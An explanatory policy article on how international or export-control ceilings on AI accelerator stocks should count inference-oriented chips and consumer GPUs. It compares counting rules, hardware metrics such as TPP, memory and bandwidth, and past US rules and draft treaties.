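# Counting inference chips and consumer GPUs in limits on AI chip stocks

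## Chip-stock ceilings and what training and inference need from a chip

A chip-stock ceiling limits the total quantity of AI accelerators that a country or company may hold, however it uses them. An AI accelerator is a processor built or widely used for the matrix arithmetic in AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers of the largest models need thousands of these chips, and only a handful of firms can make them, so hardware is one of the few inputs to AI that an outside party can hope to count.

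Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training sets or changes a model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. Most proposals to limit hardware are motivated by concern about training, so drafters will hear arguments that chips suited to inference, or graphics cards in gaming PCs, should count for less or not at all. The strength of those arguments depends on what training and inference each need from a chip.

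### Limits on runs, clusters and stocks

A ceiling on stocks is one of several limits an agreement could set. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets two others, one on training runs and one on clusters of chips. It prohibits any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-center GPUs, about $500,000 worth in 2025, must be in a declared, monitored facility. A cluster at that limit, running at full rated speed, needs about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

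Neither limit by itself caps how many accelerators a country owns. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan, a country that decided to break the agreement would already have the chips and might act before anyone could stop it. They note that if the world had decommissioned its chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They accept the risk of leaving the chips in place in order to keep existing AI services running.

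A stock ceiling addresses that risk directly by limiting what a party could do the day after it left the agreement. Verifying it requires counting the chips but not knowing what they are computing. The drawback is that a chip answering customer-service questions counts toward the ceiling just as a chip training a new model does.

The nearest thing to a real ceiling was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. For most countries that were neither close allies nor embargoed, the rule set a maximum "installed base" of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP, a measure of arithmetic speed explained below) for 2025 through 2027, equivalent to just under 50,000 H100s. Chips that failed, were lost or left the country were subtracted from the count, so the rule limited stock rather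 than sales. Companies that passed a security review got separate allowances in each country, which rose from the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. The bureau set these allowances to stay about a year behind the size of the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

The company allowances were therefore based on an estimate about training, but the count included covered chips whatever they were used for. A country exactly at its 50,000-chip cap could have performed 10^24 operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow in one run, in under six hours at full rated speed. Real runs reach roughly 40 percent of that speed, so it would take about 14 hours. A stock ceiling of this size therefore can't replace a limit on runs, though it is more effective against the largest models than against mid-sized ones.

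The rule was never tested in practice. Companies had 120 days to comply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Commerce rescinded the rule in May 2025, just as that period ended, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). In March 2026, the US also withdrew a draft rule that would have required its approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

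The short-lived rule shows why a ceiling needs a list of the chips it covers. Its country allocation covered one export-control category, which includes chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and some slower chips with high arithmetic speed for their die area. A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 4,700 on a large, sparse die would not have counted, so a country at its cap could have kept buying them, even though 34 of them match the arithmetic speed of ten H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that any agreement built on a compute threshold has to specify which chip types it tracks. The paper limits its own analysis to AI accelerators and leaves consumer GPUs to further research. That is reasonable for a paper, but a treaty has to specify whether consumer GPUs count.

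### What a chip does in training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One step of training runs roughly as follows.

1. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies a batch of text, token by token encoded as numbers, through the model's layers and produces a prediction of each next token. It handles all positions in the text at once, because the correct continuation is already known.
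2. In the backward pass, the chip works back from the prediction errors through the same layers. For every parameter it computes a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error would change if that parameter changed.
3. Chips that have worked on different parts of the batch exchange their gradients and average them.
4. In the parameter update, a procedure called the optimizer uses the averaged gradients to adjust every parameter slightly. Then the next batch begins.

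Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token. The forward pass takes about 2N, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because each layer requires one matrix multiplication to find the gradients of its own parameters and another to pass the error back to the previous layer. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, apply this rule to Meta's LLaMA-3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, and get 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which one H100 at full rated speed would take 200 years to perform.

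The next requirement is memory, and training needs much more of it than inference. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model occupies 140 gigabytes. Inference requires room for those parameters and some working space. Training also requires room for a gradient for every parameter and the optimizer's records. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages per parameter, and developers usually store these at 32 bits alongside a 32-bit master copy of the parameters. The usual count is 2 bytes for the working parameter, 2 for the gradient and 12 for the optimizer and master copy, which makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for this model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two can hold the model for inference, while training needs at least 14, before counting the intermediate results that the forward pass stores for the backward pass.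 Engineers can reduce the total by using lower precision or recomputing intermediate results, so 16 bytes is a convention rather than a minimum.

The last requirement is fast links between chips. A job of 200 chip-years has to run on hundreds or thousands of chips, which must synchronize the parameters after every step. Suppose 1,024 H100s train the 70-billion-parameter model on batches of 4 million tokens, with 16 chips to each copy of the model. At full speed, the arithmetic for one step takes about 1.7 seconds. The gradients at 16 bits come to 140 gigabytes. Sending them once would take 45 seconds if each copy had a link of 25 gigabits per second to the others, the speed at which Scher and colleagues start to treat separate machines as one cluster. The chips would then be idle more than nine-tenths of the time. A link like those between H100s inside a server, at about 450 gigabytes per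 second each way, would carry the same data in a third of a second. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* calls a model communication bound when communication takes longer than computation. At that point, adding chips stops helping much. Developers can reduce the problem by compressing gradients or exchanging them less often, so slow links hinder large training runs but don't prevent them.

### What a chip does in inference

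Inference uses only the forward pass and runs in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, much as in training, and stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to run the model again for each one, reading all the parameters and the growing cache from memory.

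Which phase matters more depends on the use. In ordinary chat, where prompts are short and answers long, decode takes most of the time. Work with long inputs, such as searching through documents, spends a significant fraction of its time in prefill, according to Schreiber, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha.

The two phases strain different parts of the chip. Three things bound any computation, as How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* sets out: how fast the chip does arithmetic, how fast it can move data, and how much data it can store. The first two combine in a formula known as the roofline model. If P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it moves data between main memory and arithmetic units), and I the number of operations the task performs per byte moved, then

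achievable speed = min(P, B × I).

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move about 3.35 trillion bytes per second to or from memory, a ratio of about 295 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of a task that performs fewer than 295 operations on each byte it fetches, while arithmetic throughput limits one that performs more.

The next example runs the 70-billion-parameter model on two H100s, ignoring the cache and the time the chips spend communicating. In *Inference Arithmetic*, Finn calculates that prefill for a 1,024-token prompt takes 142 trillion operations, at two operations per parameter per token. The other figures are calculated in the same way.

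| Task | Operations | Time for the arithmetic | Time to read the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 1,024-token prompt | 142 trillion | 72 ms | 21 ms |
| Decode, one token for one user | 0.14 trillion | 0.07 ms | 21 ms |
| Decode, one token each for 295 users | 41 trillion | 21 ms | 21 ms |

In prefill, the chips read each parameter once and use it for 1,024 tokens, so their arithmetic speed limits how fast they run. In decode for a single user, they read all 140 gigabytes to produce one token, and the arithmetic units are busy only about 1/300 of the time. Doubling the chips' arithmetic speed would therefore nearly halve the prefill time but barely speed up decode. Arithmetic limits training even more than prefill, because each copy of the model in the example above handles more than 60,000 tokens per step.

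The last row of the table matters most for a ceiling. An operator who decodes for many users together reads the parameters once for all of them, and at about 295 simultaneous tokens the main matrix multiplications become limited by arithmetic. Finn's *How fast can an LLM go?* derives this threshold in general form. In practice, the cache fills the memory well before then. Patel and Singh put it at 1.3 gigabytes for one conversation of about 4,000 tokens with a model of this design (LLaMA-2 70B), so 295 conversations need nearly 400 gigabytes, and the two H100s have room for about fifteen. More chips add room, but each conversation has its own cache to read, so this part of decode stays limited by bandwidth however many users share the chip. Baseten's *Calculating Inference Bottlenecks* has a decode example that reaches 62 operations per byte, well short of 295.

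A company designing a chip mainly for decode would therefore prioritize memory bandwidth and capacity, and could spend less on arithmetic and long-distance links.

### TPP and H100-equivalents

A ceiling needs a unit. US export controls supply one in TPP, whose official definition is in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in the Federal Register:

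TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. In the rule's example, a chip can reach a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts.

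For the H100, the published 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second already include the factor of two, so

TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824.

Using the 8-bit figure, about 1,979 trillion, gives practically the same answer. The rule counts only dense arithmetic. Starting from the larger number on Nvidia's data sheet is a common mistake, because that number assumes sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero when at least two of every four values are zero.

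An amount of hardware in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s that would match it on a stated measure. Scher and colleagues use arithmetic speed, so one H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. A chip with a TPP of 3,956 is a quarter of an H100-equivalent. They acknowledge that other properties, including memory, matter in training, but judge that operations per second matter more. The arithmetic above supports this judgment for training and prefill, as long as the chips have enough memory and fast enough links.

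TPP is a poor measure of decode performance because it doesn't include memory bandwidth, memory size or interconnect. Nvidia's H20, for example, has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth, so it can generate text faster than its TPP suggests. Scher and colleagues don't rely on TPP alone either. Their rules cover any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in arithmetic or in total memory (1,280 gigabytes). They added the memory test to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small clusters. A limit stated in "H100-equivalents" is therefore unclear unless it specifies how equivalence is measured.

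### Where one class of chip ends

Training depends more on arithmetic, memory capacity and links between chips, and decode depends more on memory bandwidth. These are differences of degree, so they don't define two kinds of chip. Prefill is close to the first half of a training step. Serving many users at once brings decode closer to being limited by arithmetic. Models too large for one chip need fast links for inference as well. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model write answers and then update it on the graded results, so much of the training is decode.

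The dividing point also moves over time. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit arithmetic speed has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth have doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over five years at those rates, arithmetic speed would grow elevenfold and bandwidth nearly threefold, so the H100's ratio of 295 operations per byte would rise to about 1,200 in a successor. A rule that called a chip "inference-oriented" because its ratio was low by one year's standards would therefore sort chips differently a few years later.

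Official definitions don't provide a ready-made line either. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary*, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) keeps for Congress, defines a GPU as a chip widely used both to train and to run AI models. Scher and colleagues write that "there isn't a bright line that distinguishes AI chips from non-AI chips". They define AI chips broadly enough to include hardware that someone could repurpose, and leave the precise wording to an annex. Owners could probably repurpose even inference-optimized chips for training with some effort, according to Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which lists Groq's chips and Amazon's Inferentia as examples.

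The drafter of a ceiling has to write that annex, which needs a measurement, a cut-off, and a number for how much a chip below the cut-off counts. If the cut-off is low, the ceiling starts to cover chips in gaming PCs, but if it is high, a party can amass large numbers of chips just below it.

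## Choosing a counting rule: exempt, discount, cap separately or count in full

A stock ceiling works as a weighted sum. Each class of chip has a counting weight, which is the number of H100-equivalents for which one chip of that class counts. If a party holds n₁ chips with weight w₁, n₂ chips with weight w₂ and so on, it complies as long as

n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … ≤ C,

where C is the ceiling. For a top data-center GPU, the natural weight is its arithmetic speed divided by an H100's. For consumer GPUs and inference-oriented chips (those whose specifications favor running models over training them), drafters have four options. They can exempt the chips, which means a weight of zero. They can discount them, with a weight above zero but below their relative speed. They can put them under a separate cap, or they can count them in full.

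Suppose the ceiling is 50,000 H100-equivalents and a party already holds 40,000 H100s. It wants to add a chip with a TPP of 3,956, a quarter of an H100's.

| Rule for the slower chip | Weight in the main ceiling | Slower chips the party could add | Most arithmetic speed any party could hold, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 0 | No limit | No limit |
| Discount by half | 0.125 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
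| Separate cap of 60,000 chips | None | 60,000 | 65,000 |
| Count in full | 0.25 | 40,000 | 50,000 |

The last column assumes that a party picks the mix of chips that gives it the most arithmetic. Under the discount, the party would buy no H100s and fill the ceiling with 400,000 slower chips. Discounting a chip by half therefore doubles the ceiling for any party willing to use that chip.

### The four rules

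An exemption makes most sense for hardware spread among millions of owners who each have very little of it. Finding and counting every gaming PC would take far more effort than it was worth. But an exemption doesn't limit how much exempt hardware a party can hold, so a party that wants more computing power will buy it, and chipmakers will design products to qualify. Drafters can address this by exempting small holdings rather than a whole class of chip, so that a gamer's graphics card is exempt but a warehouse of them isn't. This works for consumer GPUs but helps much less with inference-oriented data-center chips, because their owners usually hold thousands of them. Drafters could also exempt only chips that the manufacturer has deliberately made impractical for training, but these inference-only chips are mainly a proposal so far.

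A discount can weight chips by what the ceiling is meant to limit. If the slower chip's memory and links make it half as effective at training per unit of arithmetic, then 400,000 of them train about as well as 50,000 H100s, and a discount by half is right. But the discount is an estimate, and any error applies to the whole stock. If engineers later raise the chip's effectiveness from 50 to 80 percent, the same 400,000 chips train about as well as 80,000 H100s, without the party buying any more. The usual remedy is to base the weight on the best performance anyone has demonstrated and to revise it on a schedule. This helps, but raising a weight puts some parties over the ceiling with chips they bought lawfully, so the agreement has to specify what happens then.

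Arms control has used discounts before. The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union counted a heavy bomber without long-range cruise missiles as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Negotiators accepted this partly because bombers are slower than ballistic missiles and so less useful for a surprise attack. Unlike a bomber's speed, a chip's usefulness for training can improve through a software update.

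With a separate cap, a party may hold a fixed quantity of the lower class on top of what the main cap allows. Negotiators don't need an exchange rate between the classes, and they know the worst case when they sign. In the example it is 65,000 H100-equivalents, however well the slower chips turn out to perform in training. START I also had more than one limit, allowing each side 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, as Scher and colleagues note. The drawback is that negotiators must agree on a second number and on a boundary between the classes, which parties have reason to dispute because any chip moved into the lower class frees up room under the main cap. The second cap limits that gain to 15,000 H100-equivalents, even if a party gets every borderline chip reclassified. Drafters could also attach conditions to the second cap, such as requiring that the chips stay in small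 fixed groups without fast links to other groups.

Counting every chip in full removes the need for classes, so chipmakers gain nothing by redesigning a product to fit one. Conversion (using exempt or discounted chips to train large models) also stops being a way around the ceiling, because the chips already count at their full speed. The objection is that this rule counts chips running a hospital's transcription service the same way as chips used for a training run. Parties can respond by agreeing on a higher ceiling. With a ceiling of 65,000, the party in the example could add 100,000 slower chips, but it could instead add 25,000 H100s, which the separate cap would prevent. For the same total, full counting is therefore simpler than a separate cap but looser on the chips that matter most for training.

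### Existing proposals monitor clusters

The proposals below set thresholds for monitoring rather than ceilings on stocks, so none directly specifies how a ceiling should count inference chips and consumer GPUs. They do show how drafters have decided which chips to count.

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the 16 H100-equivalent limit defines a "covered chip cluster". Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. The government must register the type, number and location of the chips in every covered cluster and update the register every 90 days. Inspectors monitor any large enough cluster that someone could configure to train or run AI models, whatever the chips are for.

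A country could comply with all of this and still own ten million H100s in declared facilities. It could also own any number of chips in separate clusters below the limit, provided nobody combined them, rotated them between sites to evade monitoring or used them for prohibited training. The draft also requires that every newly made AI chip be tracked and that production halt wherever tracking is impossible.

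The draft's definition of an AI chip explicitly includes chips designed for inference but leaves the details to an annex. A Coalition Technical Body would propose changes to the technical definitions. If waiting posed a security risk, the body's director-general could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the council's initial members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. A stock ceiling could use the same procedure to change its counting weights, but a new weight would reduce some countries' allowances more than others', so members would have more reason to veto it.

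A related draft treaty accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The definitions in its *Article II* are nearly identical to those of Scher and colleagues. It rounds the H100's TPP to 15,840 instead of 15,824, which makes no practical difference. More importantly, it measures a cluster by computing capacity alone, without the memory test that Scher and colleagues added.

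A memory test changes the result a great deal for inference-oriented chips. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and, in its original version, 96 gigabytes of memory. Under the treaty's wording, an owner could connect 106 H20s without monitoring. Under Scher and colleagues' wording, 14 would exceed the limit, because together they have more memory than 16 H100s. A memory test can therefore bring inference chips under a rule without naming them or creating a class for them.

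Both drafts are meant to leave ordinary people alone. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few individuals own that much hardware, and they say nobody would cross the limit by accident with "a few old gaming consoles". They also consider a limit of 8. A footnote to *Article II* describes the article's limit as twice the one the book calls clearly safe.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the policies in eight proposals for international agreements, but leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis. They class policies in only two of the proposals as caps on chip production, which are the closest to limits on stocks. One of the two, by Scher and colleagues, is also the only proposal with export controls on chips not made for AI. Most of the proposals focus on monitoring chips that inspectors already know about.

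### What the AI Diffusion Rule's caps counted

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, many chips did not count toward a country's cap. The standard cap was 790 million TPP (about 49,900 H100s), and a capped country could get up to twice that if its government gave the United States security assurances.

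| Hardware in a capped country | Did it draw on the cap? |
|---|---|
| Top-tier data-center chips exported under an ordinary license from 2025 | Yes, at full TPP |
| The same chips, bought under the small-order exception | No |
| The same chips, owned by a company that had passed a security review | No, the company had a separate limit |
| The same chips, exported before 2025 | No |
| The same chips, held by private firms to develop, make or store such hardware | No |
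| Chips in the next export-control tier down | No |
| Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers | No, under a separate license exception |

The top tier consisted of chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. The tier below mostly covered chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a lower performance density. The rule counted top-tier data-center chips in full and exempted everything else, including the H20, which generates text very well.

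The bureau considered how chips would be used in only a few places. For example, the exception for firms that make or store hardware didn't apply to anyone who would use the chips to train a model. For ordinary buyers under the cap, the bureau counted by type of chip and type of holder, which it could read from export paperwork.

The small-order exception let each buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equal to 1,700 H100s. These orders were outside the cap, because the bureau counted only the chips it had licensed and these orders needed no license. The rule states the exemption outright for hardware makers, but for small orders it has to be inferred from the method of counting. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, puts the quantities well below what is needed to train the most advanced models.

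Whether 1,700 H100s is a small number depends on how much computation a model's training requires. At 40 percent of full speed, they would take nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the rule controlled models themselves. But they would take only 17 days to perform 10^24, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow in a single training run.

Small orders also add up. Thirty buyers using the exception in full would have brought in 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the country's cap for three years. The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to make this difficult. Subsidiaries shared their parent company's allowance, suppliers had to ship directly rather than through distributors, and the exception didn't cover transfers within the country. Each buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and exporters had to report shipments of about 200 H100s or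 more. But the exception had no national limit, so any number of buyers could use it. A stock ceiling that exempts small holdings would need a national limit on the exempt total.

The allowances for companies that had passed a security review were much larger. Several of them could operate in one country, each with its own limit of 320,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, without affecting the country's cap. A country with three such companies could have held about a million H100s. The 790 million TPP cap therefore limited only what buyers without special status could hold, partly to push them to apply for that status.

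The rule also measured stock less directly than the term "installed base" suggests. The bureau would track progress toward the cap by adding up licenses issued since the start of 2025. This made counting easy, since every license application had to include a purchase order and a TPP total. But it left out earlier chips, so a country with 20,000 H100s at the end of 2024 could build up to nearly 70,000. Only the companies with special status had to report their actual inventory, twice a year. An agreement between rivals couldn't rely on licenses this way, because each party would want to know what the other already had.

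The rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 ended enforcement but left the rule's text in the regulations, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted at the time. Commerce did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

The draft replacement that Commerce withdrew in March 2026 would also have set stricter requirements for larger quantities of chips. An industry source called it "diffusion 2.0" (Axios, *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, 2026). Shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs would have had a fairly simple review, while a company with more than 200,000 in one country would have needed that country's government to take part (Capital Brief, *US drafts rules requiring American approval for all AI chip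 exports worldwide*).

The rule Commerce published in November 2026 returns to licensing by destination. It restores the earlier license requirements for certain groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires a license for chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. This provision addresses a gap that a stock ceiling also has, because a party could stay under its ceiling and rent chips abroad. Under any counting rule, drafters have to decide whether rented chips count toward the owner's total, the user's or both.

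### The case for lenient treatment

Treating inference chips leniently would preserve the benefits of existing models. Scher and colleagues want to stop the development of more capable general models, for decades if necessary, but they want people to keep using current ones, and they leave room for self-driving cars and medical technology. A cap that counted every inference chip in full would make those uses compete with training for the same allowance, and a government that valued training more might cut them.

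How much this matters depends on the size of the ceiling. Take the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, with 1.3 gigabytes of cache for each conversation of about 4,000 tokens. A server with eight H100s can hold one copy of the model and about 380 conversations, and its memory bandwidth limits each conversation to about 40 tokens a second at most. A country with 50,000 H100s could run about 2.4 million such conversations at once. That is a lot for a mid-sized country, so a ceiling at the Diffusion Rule's level wouldn't have shut down ordinary chatbots. The same ceiling would be much tighter for larger models, or for AI agents that work around the clock with long documents in memory.

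Monitoring would also cost less. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as the quantities of concern get smaller, detecting hidden hardware is the first part of an agreement to fail. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Sales and company records help, but the research group Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. If more than a fifth of the most expensive chips are hard to trace, inspectors have little chance of accurately counting graphics cards that shops sell to anyone. Counting them could also weaken the agreement, because each side could accuse the other of falsifying a number that neither can verify.

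Counting consumer GPUs in full also raises privacy concerns, because it would mean registering, and perhaps inspecting, people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is feasible and consider it morally undesirable. Under their draft, governments need only make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales and notice when someone assembles a large cluster.

The arguments about monitoring and privacy are strong for consumer GPUs in private hands, but they hardly apply to a data center with 20,000 inference-oriented chips. Such a site has a large power connection and a corporate owner, and a simple count would expose few secrets. The case for treating its chips leniently depends on the value of the services they provide, and a separate cap or a higher ceiling would also protect those services without allowing unlimited accumulation.

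### The case for counting inference chips in full

Training creates a model's capabilities, but the model affects the world only when someone runs it. A party with 1,000 chips can run far fewer copies of a dangerous model than a party with 100,000. Scher and colleagues focus on training because they hope to act before anyone has trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm. They acknowledge that an agreement also has to control inference once such a model exists, or once AI can do much of the work of AI research. Controlling inference directly would require more invasive measures than their draft contains. A ceiling that counts inference chips would at least limit how many copies a party could run, without requiring inspectors to read anyone's prompts.

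The strength of this argument depends on how much the parties worry about deployment. If they worry only about someone training a more capable model, the number of copies of existing models doesn't matter to them, and the case for full counting has to rest on the risk of conversion.

The distinction between training and inference is also weakening. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, so inference hardware can do much of the work of a training program. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer on each question, which partly substitutes for training that an agreement prohibits.

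Modifying an existing model takes much less computation than training a new one. Scher and colleagues therefore cap further training of models that predate their agreement at 10^23 operations, a tenth of the cap for new models. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would take about six months to reach that cap, and 1,700 would take less than two days. An operator that runs models for customers has both the chips and the models, so exempting its hardware would leave a large stock of chips uncounted where someone could most easily use them to modify a model.

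Exemptions also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 16 H100s' worth of hardware could do as much in training three years from now as about 430 H100s can today. To hold capability constant over those three years, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 0.6, which one or two gaming PCs could match. They propose restricting research on AI algorithms to address this. Without such restrictions, or the means to enforce them, an agreement would have to keep shrinking any exemption based on quantity until it no longer covered the home computers it was meant to protect.

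Full counting also has a weakness if the aim is to limit deployment. A TPP-based weight counts an H20 as 0.15 of an H100, although the H20 can produce text at least as fast when memory bandwidth is the limit. The rule therefore counts the H20's training capacity in full but discounts its inference capacity by more than 80 percent. Parties that want to limit both training and inference would need to include memory in the weight or set a second ceiling on total memory bandwidth.

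## Choosing the measurements that sort chips

A rule that treats some chips more leniently than others needs a test to tell them apart. A good test measures what a chip can do, so a maker can't pass it with a cheap change that leaves the chip just as useful. The candidate criteria are TPP, performance density, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, interconnect bandwidth, the number formats a chip supports, and the purpose its maker states.

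The table compares four products using their makers' specifications. Figures in parentheses are multiples of the H100's. The HTX-301 is a card with eight inference chips from the Taiwanese company Skymizer, and its figures come from *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026).

| Product | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect, each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (data center) | 15,824 (1.00) | 80 GB (1.00) | 3.35 TB/s (1.00) | 450 GB/s |
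| Nvidia H20 (data center, made for China) | 2,368 (0.15) | 96 GB (1.20) | 4.0 TB/s (1.19) | 450 GB/s |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | 6,704 (0.42) | 32 GB (0.40) | 1.79 TB/s (0.53) | 64 GB/s, through the PC's expansion slot |
| Skymizer HTX-301 (inference) | about 470 (0.03) | 512 GB (6.40) | 0.82 TB/s (0.24) | Expansion slot |

The four chips rank differently in each column. The gaming card has nearly three times the TPP of the H20 but a third of its memory, and the HTX-301 is last in arithmetic and first in memory.

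### Arithmetic speed and performance density

TPP is a better guide to performance in training than in decode, where the H20 easily outperforms the gaming card. Somala's *Ban the H20* criticized US export controls for concentrating on training hardware and leaving China able to buy chips that were good at inference.

A designer can easily lower a chip's TPP by switching off some arithmetic units or slowing the clock. But this also lowers the chip's training speed, so TPP is hard to cheat as a measure of training capacity. The main exception is a cut made in software, which an owner might reverse. A ceiling should count a reduction only if it is permanent in the hardware.

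The United States added performance density to its chip controls in 2023. According to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), the purpose was to discourage companies from combining several small chips to match a large one. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a 200-square-millimeter die has a density of 10, above the cut-off of 5.92, so the controls cover it even though its TPP is well under 4,800.

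The H100 has a die of 814 square millimeters and a density of 19.4. The RTX 5090's density is about 8.9, so a density test also catches high-end gaming cards. The H20's is 2.9, because Nvidia used the same large die as the H100 and disabled much of its arithmetic hardware.

Nvidia's H20 passed the density rule, with unused silicon counted toward its area, and it runs large language models well. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, had predicted in 2023 that Nvidia couldn't get around the rule, even by adding blank silicon, and that no chip that passed the rules would run these models efficiently. Adding unused silicon means paying for a bigger die that does no more arithmetic, but the extra cost isn't prohibitive.

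A stock ceiling needs performance density much less than export controls do. Export controls apply to one chip at a time, so a buyer can get around a TPP limit with many small chips. A ceiling covers the total a party holds, so ten small chips count as much as one chip ten times as fast. Density matters only if the ceiling exempts chips below some minimum size. The US definition of density, however, counts only die area made with modern, non-planar transistors. The HTX-301's chips use an older 28-nanometer process, so they have no die area under that definition and their density can't be calculated.

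### Memory bandwidth and capacity

Memory bandwidth is the closest equivalent to TPP for decode. Lowering it to get under a limit also makes the chip generate text more slowly, so designers have little to gain from doing so. Memory bandwidth also separates data-center chips from gaming cards fairly well. As Del Sozzo and colleagues describe, Nvidia has used high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory dies next to the processor, in its data-center GPUs since 2016, while its desktop cards use a cheaper type. A cut-off of 2.5 terabytes per second would put the H100 and H20 above the line and the RTX 5090 below it.

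The same cut-off would miss the HTX-301, which uses ordinary computer memory, and any future gaming cards or cheap accelerators that made up for low speed with large numbers. Peak bandwidth also doesn't predict decode speed exactly. Chen, in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured single-user decode for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs, and concluded that the usual account, in which speed follows bandwidth, is true but incomplete.

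Memory capacity determines how many chips are needed to hold a model, and it also affects how useful high bandwidth is. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) notes that a chip benefits fully from high bandwidth only when everything the task needs fits in memory, because otherwise it has to fetch data over a much slower link.

Memory capacity is a poor measure by itself because designers can easily raise or lower it. Nvidia later sold an H20 with 141 gigabytes instead of 96 and the same arithmetic performance. Groq's inference chip keeps all its memory on the die and has only 0.23 gigabytes, but about 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth. A limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, would allow more than 5,500 Groq chips, although 43 would exceed the arithmetic performance of 16 H100s.

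A capacity test also catches machines that nobody means to regulate. Apple used to sell a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with up to 512 gigabytes of memory that its graphics processor can use. If such computers counted as AI hardware, three of them would exceed 1,280 gigabytes.

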